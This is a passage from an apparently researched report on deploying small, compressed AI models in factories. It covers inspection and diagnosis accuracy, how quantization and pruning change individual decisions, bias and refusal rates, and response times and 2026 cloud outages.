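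Missing about 30 per cent of defects would be unacceptable on most production lines, although rejecting a sheet of steel doesn't require finding every scratch on it. All four models are tiny by data-centre standards, so the study shows that size matters little among models a local computer could run, not how a large hosted model would do on the same pictures.

Research on anomaly detection also suggests that smaller models can perform about as well as larger ones. *KairosAD* (Khan, Fummi and Capogrosso, 2025) describes a model that has 78 per cent fewer parameters than the leading one and runs four times as fast. The team installed it on a laboratory production line in Verona. The model's AUROC was comparable to the leading model's on two public collections, MVTec AD and VisA. AUROC is the probability that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random sound one, so 0.5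 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no factory would choose, so two models with equal scores can still miss different numbers of defects at the threshold a plant uses.

Sometimes a method can be changed to need less computation. PatchCore, a popular method, stores features from images of defect-free products and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones. In *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge*, Stropeni, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) made a lighter version that first searches a compressed copy of the stored features, then calculates exact distances only for the most likely matches. They conclude that this version suits edge hardware.

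Speed is of little use if detection fails. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tests methods that have to learn one product after another, as on a production line that changes what it makes. The fastest method on a Raspberry Pi, DNE, took 560 milliseconds per image but did little better than guessing. EfficientAD took 35 milliseconds on a Jetson, but its detection collapsed as the products changed. DINOSaur still detected defects and took 92 milliseconds on the Jetson, or about 11 images a second, which is enough for many lines.

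Larger forecasting models aren't always more accurate, either. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) compares nine models that forecast the next values in a series of numbers, such as sensor readings. Chronos-2-small was the fastest, at 6.4 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and the third most accurate. The slowest, a 2.5-billion-parameter model called Toto, took 15 times as long and scored 0.9 points lower on accuracy. Toto didn't fit on the Raspberry Pi at 32 bits per parameter, though at 16 bits it would need only about 4.7 GB. The accuracy scores come from a general forecasting benchmark, so a plant would need to test the models on readings from its own machines.

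Some industrial designs are even smaller. *Triplet Feature Fusion for Equipment Anomaly Prediction* (2026) uses a time-series model with 133,438 parameters and a file of decision rules under 3 megabytes, which together fit on a controller without a graphics processor. The researchers argue that this is enough to predict equipment anomalies. The design also needs a 560-million-parameter language model to process equipment names, but that model runs only once, during preparation.

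Larger models probably reduce errors so little on narrow tasks because the training data is limited. Once a model has learned all it can about scratches from a few hundred pictures, adding parameters doesn't help.

### Open-ended diagnosis

Wang and Woisetschläger (2026), in *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, tested how well small language models diagnose faults, which requires deciding what evidence to look for, combining it and ruling out other causes. They used ITBench, a benchmark of tasks from running large computer systems, and selected the 60 they could score against a known cause. In the 25 cost tasks, the model had to find which service had caused an unexpected rise in a cloud bill. In the 35 reliability tasks, it had to find the origin of a failure among many connected services.

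The models worked as agents, using the result of each action to choose the next. They could search logs and alerts, look up which components were connected, and rank the suspected causes. In one cost task, the first tool call returned two candidates, a storage service and a computing service. The model repeated the analysis over a narrower period, confirmed the storage service and gave it as its answer. Each model could make one tool call at a time and had at most 12 steps. Wang and Woisetschläger gave every model the same instructions and averaged three runs with different random seeds.

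Three sizes of Qwen's coding model tied for the best result, 33.9 per cent, so a plant using either of the larger two on these tasks would have waited longer for the same result. The version with 7 billion parameters took 1.45 seconds per task, compared with 3.35 seconds for the 14-billion version and 6.22 seconds for the 32-billion version.

Size was also a poor guide to scores in the other model families. Phi 3.5, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored close to zero, while its successor of the same size scored 28.6 per cent. The newer model took 27 seconds per task, more than four times as long as the largest Qwen coder. Mistral's best model scored 25 per cent.

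The three-way tie is limited evidence for small models. With only 60 tasks, a score of 34 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, so the test could miss a modest advantage for the larger versions. Wang and Woisetschläger found that a 7-billion-parameter model can equal a 32-billion one, but they did not test any of the leading hosted models that a plant could rent. They note that much larger models, many of them proprietary, usually get the highest scores on ITBench's public leaderboard.

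The type of task affected scores much more than model size did. The top scores were about 56 to 63 per cent on cost diagnosis but only 6 to 10 per cent on reliability diagnosis. Cost tasks mostly involve finding a pattern in structured billing records, so they are closer to a narrow task. Reliability tasks require the model to piece together logs, alerts and connections between services. With scores this low, a plant could hardly rely on any of these models for reliability diagnosis.

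Wang and Woisetschläger also recorded how the models failed. A wrong answer means that the model finished its investigation but named the wrong cause. A failed execution means that the model made faulty tool calls or ran out of steps before finishing. The table averages over all the models in each family. The last two columns don't always add up to 100 per cent because the table includes only the most common reasons for failure.

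| Family and task | Mean accuracy | Wrong answer, share of failures | Failed execution, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, cost | 49.7% | 90.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, reliability | 5.9% | 89.3% | 10.3% |
| Phi, cost | 35.5% | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| Phi, reliability | 1.3% | 30.1% | 68.2% |
| Mistral, cost | 33.3% | 58.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral, reliability | 2.2% | 52.9% | 46.2% |

Wang and Woisetschläger describe execution failures as dominant for both Phi and Mistral, but wrong answers make up more than half of Mistral's failures. Software can detect a failed execution immediately and call a technician, but a wrong answer looks just like a right one, so the technician may replace a healthy pump before anyone notices. Qwen was the most accurate family, but most of its failures were wrong answers.

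Response times would be much longer on cheap hardware. Wang and Woisetschläger ran every model on an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, a powerful workstation graphics processor, as a stand-in for edge equipment. In tests by Renney and colleagues, a Jetson produced about 9 tokens per second with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If speed falls in proportion to size, a 7-billion-parameter model would produce about 2 tokens per second and take about 50 seconds to write 100 tokens. It would also have to read the logs first. Even with a one-sentence prompt, the small model took more than 2 seconds to produce its first token on the Jetson and 26 seconds on a bare Raspberry Pi.

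The exact scores may not carry over to a factory, because they come from computer services rather than equipment such as pumps and furnaces. But *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of everyday requests to language models, similarly found that local models can handle most current requests, while demanding questions in fields such as engineering more often need a leading hosted model. Some of its comparisons pick the best answer from more than 20 local models, which overstates how well local hardware would perform in a plant, which would normally install only one model.

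Small models can do better when other software checks their work, as in the system by Fiter and colleagues. They recommend at least two rounds of repair with a logic program and advise against using a language model as the judge when extracting the details. A logic program can check whether a description breaks a formal rule, but it can't confirm what actually happened, such as whether a bearing caused a stoppage.

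### Tool calls from very small models

An operator assistant on a cheap board may need to look up a sensor reading or create a maintenance ticket. It does this by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five models with about 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on this task, running them on only an ordinary processor.

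The researchers wrote 100 prompts for five simulated tools, such as a calculator and an email program. Every prompt named the correct tool and listed all the values, so the model only had to copy them into JSON, a common format for structured data. Each model answered the prompts twice, first by always choosing the most likely next token and then by choosing at random among the likely ones.

Software then stripped any extra text and checked whether the remaining call was correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 75 per cent when it always picked the most likely token and 79 per cent when it sampled tokens randomly. The 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 72 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. The other three models never exceeded 7 per cent, though each had more than twice as many parameters as the smaller Qwen. Only 5 of the 1,000 original replies were valid JSON, so a program that expected exact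 JSON would have rejected almost all of them.

Most of the 658 failures were formatting errors. Of these failures, 588 contained no readable JSON, and only three were recorded as having a wrong value. An average could also hide complete failure at one task. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always chose the most likely next token, it got every calculation, email and to-do item right but every weather request wrong, because all 20 weather replies had formatting that the software couldn't repair.

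These results probably understate what a well-prepared small model can do. Only one of the five had been tuned for chat, and Shahriar and Mastoi didn't use the models' own prompt formats. Developers can also restrict a model's output to valid JSON, which would prevent many of the formatting errors but wouldn't ensure that the model chose the right action. But real requests are harder, because operators rarely name the tool and spell out every value.

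The models were also slow, with the larger Qwen averaging about 31 seconds for replies of up to 50 tokens and the smaller one 11. Shahriar and Mastoi didn't record which processor they used or test any edge boards, and they ran the models without compression, so these times are only a rough guide for a plant. They conclude that a model with a 21 per cent failure rate shouldn't take actions unsupervised.

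A more recent family, Google's Gemma 4, did much better in an informal test. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) reports one person's trial of three sizes on a laptop. Every size got at least 13 of 14 tool calls right and passed between 80 and 84 of the same 87 checks. The smallest did worse on a separate set of six multi-step agent tasks, passing three, or five when it wrote notes to itself before answering. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that reliable tool calls no longer require a large model, even if longer tasks remain difficult.

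### How far local models trail the frontier

Frontier models are the most capable available at a given time. In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single top-end gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is its most recent estimate for consumer hardware. The real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks than larger ones.

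Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* reports that in April 2026 rankings, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This matched the medium setting of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, while the leading hosted models scored 57. But the Qwen model needs 17 to 20 GB of memory, more than twice what a Jetson Orin Nano has.

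Newer estimates give shorter gaps, but most of the models they cover are too large for cheap hardware. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model that spring, needs around 600 GB of memory. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity.

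For models of about 8 billion parameters, the evidence is less clear. Engadget describes them as a long way from the frontier. But in Epoch AI's data, one such model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 61 per cent in May 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading hosted model, had scored 60 per cent seven months earlier. The small model achieves its score partly by writing out long chains of reasoning. At 2 tokens per second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take 25 minutes, which may be acceptable for a maintenance report but not for a technician standing beside a stopped machine.

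## What compression changes that average accuracy does not show

Compression can change many of a model's answers while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, 50 of its right answers turn wrong and 40 of its wrong answers turn right. The model now gets 690 right, so its accuracy has fallen by only one percentage point, but 90 answers have changed. Researchers call these changes flips.

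The average shows only the difference between 50 and 40. The 50 new errors may matter more to the plant, because they occur in cases that the original model handled correctly when engineers approved it.

### Why the average barely moves

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantized versions on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of the original, but 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right under every method except one 8-bit method, which caused almost no such changes. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have increased the totals by 20 to 40 per cent.

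Dutta and colleagues explain why the gains nearly cancel the losses, even though a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Their explanation is based on the margin, the gap between the probabilities that the model gives its top two options. Quantization adds small errors to those probabilities, so the top two options are most likely to swap places when the margin is small. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average margin on one set of exam questions was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers changed more easily.

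A 4-bit version of that model changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If the original had 600 right and 400 wrong, 30 right answers would turn wrong and 53 wrong answers would change. About 18 of those 53 would become right if the new answers were picked at random. The actual number would be higher because the model tends to give the right answer a higher probability than the other remaining options.

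*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula for reward models, which score the answers of other models during training:

probability of a flip = Φ(−|m| ÷ σ)

Here m is the margin before compression, σ is the typical size of the error that quantization adds to it, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The chance of flipping is 31 per cent for a case with a margin of half σ, 16 per cent at one σ and about 2 per cent at two σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9 to 100 per cent of flips had margins below two σ. The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges. For one small model, it predicted that 23.6 per cent of cases would flip, but 37.6 per cent did. Checking borderline cases should therefore find most flips, but some models also change answers with large margins.

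A model's decisions can flip without any compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. Restarting the server, switching software or processing several questions together changed 0 to 0.92 per cent of decisions. Quantizing to 8 bits changed 0.88 to 2.12 per cent, and quantizing to 4 bits changed 3.50 to 5.79 per cent. A plant that sees 1 per cent of decisions change at 8 bits can't be sure that compression is responsible.

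In an extreme example of losses and gains nearly cancelling out, the 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer of 31,275 questions right than the original. Compression had changed 436 answers from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

### Losses concentrated in a few groups

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) examines whether quantization makes models more biased. It tests five compressed versions of each of ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 13 sets of questions. Up to 21 per cent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased after compression, even when the overall bias score did not change significantly. That maximum comes from open-ended conversations, in which another language model judged the replies. On two sets with fixed answer options, 13 to 14 per cent of responses flipped.

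The changes affected some groups much more than others. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 per cent in one version of a 14-billion-parameter model, while biased answers about men rose by 18.6 per cent in one version of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Averaged over all the models, the changes were only −1.1 per cent for short people and +1.6 per cent for men.

Hua and colleagues found that compression was 3 to 11 times as likely to change uncertain answers as confident ones, and that 4-bit versions changed their behaviour 4 to 6 times as often as 8-bit ones. In their tests, larger models weren't consistently more stable. Dutta and colleagues found fewer flips in larger models, but they counted individual answers, whereas Hua and colleagues compared model sizes by counting significant shifts in overall bias scores. Model size is therefore an unreliable guide to how stable a model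 will be after compression.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues had raised the problem for image classifiers several years earlier, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs. They then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed differently from the overall average.

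| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes that moved differently |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 8-bit quantization (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

The significance threshold Hooker and colleagues used would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance alone, so the result for 30 per cent pruning is weak evidence of an effect. At higher levels of pruning, the effect is clear. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning. This is true of heavy pruning, but the 8-bit model had more affected classes than the lightly pruned model with the same overall accuracy.

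Hooker and colleagues also identified individual images on which the pruned and unpruned models usually disagreed. These images were already difficult for the uncompressed model, which classified only 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all test images. The 85 people who examined a sample judged that 44 per cent of the disputed images required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, but only 9 per cent of the other images did. An inspection model has to make the same sort of distinction to tell a hairline crack from a scratch.

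Later work on vision models focused more on groups that are rare in the training data. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reviews several of these studies. A follow-up by Hooker's team found that compression consistently worsened the treatment of under-represented groups. Tran and colleagues traced the unequal losses to differences in the size of each group's gradient, which measures how strongly the group's error responds to small changes in the weights. Iofinova and colleagues found that very heavy pruning increased the uncertainty of vision models' outputs and that this was linked to greater bias.

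The gradient explanation is quite intuitive. For a small change in the weights:

change in a group's error ≈ gradient of that error × change in the weights

Training reduces the average error over all examples. A fault that appears in 20 of 10,000 pictures barely affects that average, so training can finish while the error on that fault is still sensitive to small changes in the weights. Pruning then changes the weights, and accuracy may fall most on the rare fault. The evidence comes from fairness studies, so applying it to industrial faults is an inference, but faults are usually the rare classes in a factory.

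Suppose 20 of the 10,000 pictures in a test set show a rare type of crack. The original model finds 18 of them and the compressed model finds 12. The miss rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points. If the compressed model also raises six fewer false alarms, overall accuracy doesn't change.

### What language models lose

Average scores can also mislead when they cover only one kind of ability. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression techniques on more than 40 sets of test questions, using 13 measures of performance, reliability and efficiency. The table gives the share of its original score that Llama 3.1 8B kept after compression. To make the two distilled models, developers first pruned the original to about half its size.

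| Technique | Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| 8-bit quantization (SmoothQuant) | 97% | 88% | 96% |
| Half the weights removed (SparseGPT) | 86% | 48% | 88% |
| Half the weights removed (Wanda) | 84% | 40% | 73% |
| Distillation (Minitron, narrower layers) | 95% | 61% | 45% |
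| Distillation (Minitron, fewer layers) | 92% | 47% | 49% |

Quantization did best overall, and at 4 bits it also saves more memory than removing half the weights. The reasoning figures for the pruned models probably overstate how much ability they kept. One of the three reasoning tests has four options per question, and the original model scored only 33 per cent on it, so random guessing would retain 75 per cent of that score. On school mathematics problems, where guessing hardly helps, Wanda pruning reduced Llama's score from 77 to 19 per cent. The same pruning reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's score only from 87 to 76 per cent, so one model's result may be a poor guide to another's.

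Von Rad and colleagues also checked other qualities, including truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. They found that a compressed model could keep its performance but lose these qualities. Adjusting the pruning method with examples from the intended task improved reasoning by up to 50 per cent, which suggests that a plant should use its own documents for this step if it can.

Free-form answers may get worse even when scores on multiple-choice tests do not fall. Dutta and colleagues read the replies of a compressed Llama 2 model whose accuracy on one large exam was within 1 per cent of the original's. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included books from 1954. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their reading was subjective. A maintenance assistant that ignores a date limit could recommend a superseded procedure.

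Rath and Maliakkal studied another failure, in which a model stops answering "unknown" when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. They pruned three language models by three methods at four levels and collected about 2.37 million answers to 12,148 questions about people, for which the right answer was always "unknown". Removing half of Mistral 7B's weights with the Wanda method worsened its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by only 3.5 per cent, but the share of answers that relied on a stereotype rose from 28 to 52 per cent.

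The other two models were about as biased as before at this level, so the hidden failure occurred in one model out of three. At 70 per cent pruning, the models began giving stereotyped answers to 47 to 59 per cent of the questions that had never drawn one before. All three were also noticeably worse at predicting text, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. Pruning saved no storage or time on the Apple hardware used in the tests, so there is little reason to accept the risk.

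An assistant used in a plant needs to be able to report when the log doesn't show which pump failed. Rath and Maliakkal's results suggest that pruning can make a model less likely to report that information is missing, but they tested questions about social groups, not technical ones.

### The disagreement over refusals

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers disagree about whether this training survives quantization. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity during harmful and harmless requests and calculated the average difference, called the refusal direction. They compared this direction before and after compression, using a similarity score where 1 means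 identical.

Quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged, with scores of 0.99 or higher. Pruning produced scores between 0.34 and 0.90, and the pruned models generally refused less reliably. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer because they keep the original refusal mechanism. But they measured refusals only in the models whose refusal direction had changed, all of which were pruned. For the quantized models, they relied on earlier studies that found almost no loss of safety.

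*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of six models and various precision levels, scoring each for text quality, refusals, truthfulness, bias and resistance to manipulation. In the versions where the refusal direction was checked, its similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 after quantization, but some of these versions refused far fewer harmful requests. This is strong evidence that an intact refusal direction doesn't guarantee refusals.

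Kadadekar calls a version a hidden danger if its text quality stays within 2 percentage points of the original, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine of the 51 versions met this definition, and one more came close. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, the two 4-bit methods that performed well in von Rad and colleagues' tests. The largest drop in refusal rate was 68 points, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points. A score that improves when a model loses three quarters of its bits is probably not a very good measure of quality, but many companies would use one like it to approve a model.

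Models in GGUF, a file format common on local hardware, did much better. At 5 bits or more, their refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points, according to the language model that judged the replies. The 4-bit GGUF versions had similar results, although one of the six failed Kadadekar's overall review. A second language model agreed with the first on 90 per cent of the replies it checked and confirmed every hidden danger. Kadadekar worked alone and tested no model larger than about 7 billion parameters.

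Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, found smaller losses with a different 4-bit method. Depending on the model, 2 to 10 per cent of test requests were refused by the original model but not by the compressed version. They argue that models below 4 billion parameters are especially vulnerable, but their results are more mixed. After compression, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model stopped refusing 4 per cent of the requests, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral stopped refusing 9 per cent. They used only 100 requests and identified refusals by keywords, so small differences between models may be due to chance or scoring errors.

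Chhabra and Khalili seem to be right that quantization disturbs a model's refusal mechanism less than pruning does. But they go too far in treating this as a reason to trust quantized models, because some quantization methods can still weaken refusals. All these tests used general harmful requests, so a company that expects its assistant to refuse to explain how to bypass a safety interlock has to test that directly.

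### What applies to inspection models

A model that sorts pictures of welds can't refuse a request or ignore an instruction, so the findings on refusals and instruction-following don't apply to it, and neither do the exact flip rates of language models. The role of the margin probably does apply, because an image classifier also picks the option with the highest score, and small errors can reverse a close result. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) links the number of changed decisions to the number of cases with margins near zero. A production line that makes clearly good and clearly bad parts should therefore have fewer flips than one where many parts are borderline.

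In a good inspection model, the errors that compression introduces are less likely to be offset by the errors it corrects. Dutta and colleagues' models had many wrong answers that quantization could correct by accident, but an inspection model that is right 99.5 per cent of the time has very few. If compression changes many of its decisions, its overall accuracy will probably fall noticeably. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the test closely resembles the real task, as it can when a plant tests a model on pictures from its own production line.

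Even then, a miss and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount. In the earlier example, a line makes 100,000 parts a day, with 5 misses and 498 false alarms. If compression causes 5 more misses and 5 fewer false alarms, accuracy stays the same but misses double. At $500 for a miss and $1 for a false alarm, the daily cost of errors rises from about $3,000 to about $5,500.

How much compression harms an inspection model also depends on the model's spare capacity. Hooker and colleagues found that the damage was less uneven on a simpler dataset with ten classes, where pruning even 90 per cent of the weights significantly affected only two classes. They suspect that the pruned model still had enough weights for the task. Inspecting one product is a similarly narrow task, so a pruned inspection model may also have enough. But if a plant has already chosen the smallest model available, that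 model has less capacity to spare.

### What to test after compression

Before judging the compressed model, engineers should run the original twice on the same test set, restarting the software in between. Any decisions that change between runs are background noise. Engineers should then test the exact compressed file they plan to install, on the device that will use it, because chips and cameras can also cause differences.

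The next step is to compare the two models case by case. For each type of fault and each product, engineers can count how many results changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. For small samples, they can also calculate how likely such a difference would be by chance. If compression makes a model miss six cracks that it used to find and find none that it used to miss, the probability of all six changes going the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. In the opening example, a split of 50 to 40 could easily be chance, so the one-point fall in accuracy might disappear on another test.

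Rare faults need their own test set, containing every confirmed example not used in training. Borderline parts, which engineers can identify from the original model's margins, also deserve extra attention. Compression may also shift all of an anomaly detector's scores slightly, so engineers should reset the alarm threshold using the compressed model's scores.

A plant can also look for problems without labelling thousands of pictures, because Hooker and colleagues' method needs only the cases where the original and compressed models disagree. If the two disagree on 0.5 per cent of 100,000 parts, an inspector has 500 pictures to review, which takes about 42 minutes at five seconds each. Hooker and colleagues compared groups of 30 models, so a plant with one model of each kind will see more disagreements that are only noise.

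A language model should be tested directly on the jobs it will do, such as answering questions from the manual and calling tools, as well as on questions it should refuse and questions the available records can't answer. Kadadekar's results show that good scores for text quality don't make these tests unnecessary. Li and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model's precision or structure changes.

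If a 4-bit model fails, the obvious alternative is an 8-bit version, which Hua and colleagues recommend whenever possible. Moving an inspection model with 11.2 million parameters from 4 bits to 8 adds 5.6 megabytes, which matters only on the smallest devices. An 8-billion-parameter language model at 8 bits would need the more expensive 16 GB Raspberry Pi.

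## Network delay, cloud outages and device failures

An accurate model is useless to a plant if its answer comes too late or not at all. Brown and Volkswagen disagree about whether cloud hosting makes downtime more or less likely. The outages of 2026 show that hosted services can fail for most of a day and at many sites at once. Local devices mostly fail one at a time, and the resulting downtime depends largely on how quickly the plant replaces them.

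### Response time

The time between an event and the plant's reaction is the sum of five delays:

response time = capture + transmission + queueing + inference + action

A sensor takes a reading and sends it to the model, where it may wait behind earlier requests. The model then computes a result, and a machine or a person acts on it.

A reject gate is an arm that pushes faulty parts off a conveyor. If the belt moves at one metre per second and the arm is half a metre past the camera, the system has 500 milliseconds to detect a faulty part and move the arm. In the table below, the 35 milliseconds for local inference is the measured time for EfficientAD, an anomaly detector, running on a Jetson. The local queueing time is derived from that measurement, and the other figures are assumptions for a 500-kilobyte picture and a 100-megabit internet connection.

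| Step | Local model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Transmission | 4 ms | 60 ms |
| Queueing | 9 ms | 10 ms |
| Inference | 35 ms | 10 ms |
| Action | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Total | 148 ms | 180 ms |

Both arrangements are fast enough here. The picture contains 4 megabits, so uploading it takes 40 of the 60 milliseconds. On a 10-megabit-per-second connection, the upload alone would take 400 milliseconds, and the part would pass the arm before the answer arrived.

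Queueing depends on how busy the model is. If pictures arrive at random moments and each takes the same time to process, then:

average wait = ρs ÷ (2(1 − ρ))

where s is the processing time and ρ is the share of time the model is busy. At ten pictures a second, EfficientAD is busy 35 per cent of the time and the average wait is 9 milliseconds. DINOSaur, which took 92 milliseconds per image on a Jetson, would be busy 92 per cent of the time, and the average wait would be 529 milliseconds. Evenly spaced pictures would avoid the queue, because the model would finish each one before the next arrived.

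Average times also don't show the slow responses, which matter most at a gate. Engineers therefore often look at the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 per cent of responses arrive. Suppose it is 500 milliseconds on the line described earlier, which makes 100,000 parts a day, 500 of them defective. About 1,000 parts a day would then reach the arm without a decision. Letting them through would release about 5 defective parts, costing $2,500 at $500 per miss. Rejecting them would send about 995 good parts to be rechecked at $1 each, so the gate should reject by default.

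Slow responses tend to come in bunches, when a network link or server is overloaded. A plant therefore needs to measure response times on its own connection, including at busy times.

An operator alert can take longer to arrive, since a person needs several seconds to notice and react. If the plant allows ten seconds, local and cloud hosting can both deliver a simple anomaly score in time, but a local language model that explains the alarm may be too slow. Renney and colleagues measured the wait before a reply begins. On a Raspberry Pi with an add-on AI chip, it ranged from 0.55 to 10.5 seconds across four 1.5-billion-parameter models. A 3-billion-parameter model took 3.2 seconds on the Jetson's graphics processor and 59 seconds on a Pi without an add-on chip. (Their table gives the unit as milliseconds, but the values fit the measured token rates only if they are in seconds.) These are averages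 with the model already loaded, so they don't show the wait for the slowest few per cent of replies or for the first question after a restart.

A maintenance forecast can arrive hours late and still be useful. The generator model in CISA's example should give 30 days' warning, and a 22-hour outage would use up about 3 per cent of that.

### Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

Control Plane, a cloud software company, counted 18 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express (2026). Control Plane's tracker lists 62 since January 2020, including 44 from 2020 to 2025, or about seven a year. The increase may partly reflect more complete records of recent events. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that availability improved in 2025, although the worst cases became worse.

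IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025* lists failures at AWS on 20 October, Azure on 29 October, Cloudflare on 18 November and 5 December, and OpenAI on 26 November. The Azure failure disrupted Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office services, for more than eight hours. The company's service notice, *MO1181369* (2025), traces the failure to a faulty configuration change.

The durations and causes given below for 2026 come from Microsoft's own reviews in its *Azure status history* (2026). Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for hosting OpenAI's models.

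| Date in 2026 | Service or region | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 February | West US | 20 h 26 min | A transformer failed, and a control fault kept the generators from taking over |
| 24 April | East US | 11 h 52 min | A software defect in the system that distributes network settings |
| 29–30 May | West US 2 | 22 h 6 min | Lightning cut the grid supply, and cooling equipment locked itself out |
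| 29 May | Azure OpenAI, several regions | 7 h 26 min | A request-balancing service ran short of memory, and repeated requests overloaded it |
| 29 September | Azure OpenAI, Sweden Central | 5 h 55 min | A planned software deployment caused a surge of internal traffic |
| 30 September–1 October | Network gateways, many regions | 5 h 45 min | Too many delayed updates resumed at once |

These durations overstate the interruption for many customers. In West US 2, Microsoft had half of the affected virtual machines running again within two hours and about 95 per cent within eight. The 22 hours include the time two monitoring services took to clear their backlogs. The April incident mainly prevented customers from creating or changing resources, so a model already running would probably have kept working.

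Recovery can take much longer than the fault itself. In February, Microsoft had the whole data centre on generator power after three and a half hours, but some storage machines failed to restart, which delayed the recovery of computers that needed their data. Repairs can also cause outages. A five-hour network outage in West US on 23 July began with work on an optical device that was meant to make the network more reliable, as Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) recounts.

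AWS had a similar cooling problem in May, when its Northern Virginia region lost equipment after what the company called a thermal event. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* attributes the overheating to a cooling failure. The AWS updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) place the fault in a single data centre. Most services took 21 hours and 30 minutes to recover, according to Control Plane. A day after the first update, AWS had marked the incident resolved, but Couchbase's *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026) reports that a small number of machines still weren't working.

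In October, Google's London region lost power for about six hours. A fault in a programmable logic controller stopped the emergency generators from taking over. The worst losses of the year came from drone strikes on AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. Financial Express reports that both incidents were still open in November and that AWS could not restore some data stored only at those sites.

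The Microsoft failure of 12 November affected Microsoft 365 and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, by the company's times in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. It developed in four steps:

1. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix that contained a hidden defect on its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to services such as email. It caused no trouble for more than three months.
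2. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine switchover sent traffic from Teams, the company's meeting service, to the same servers. Nearly 14 per cent of them were out of service for an unrelated reason.
3. At the busiest time of the US day, the extra load triggered the defect and servers stopped responding. The system redirected their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too.
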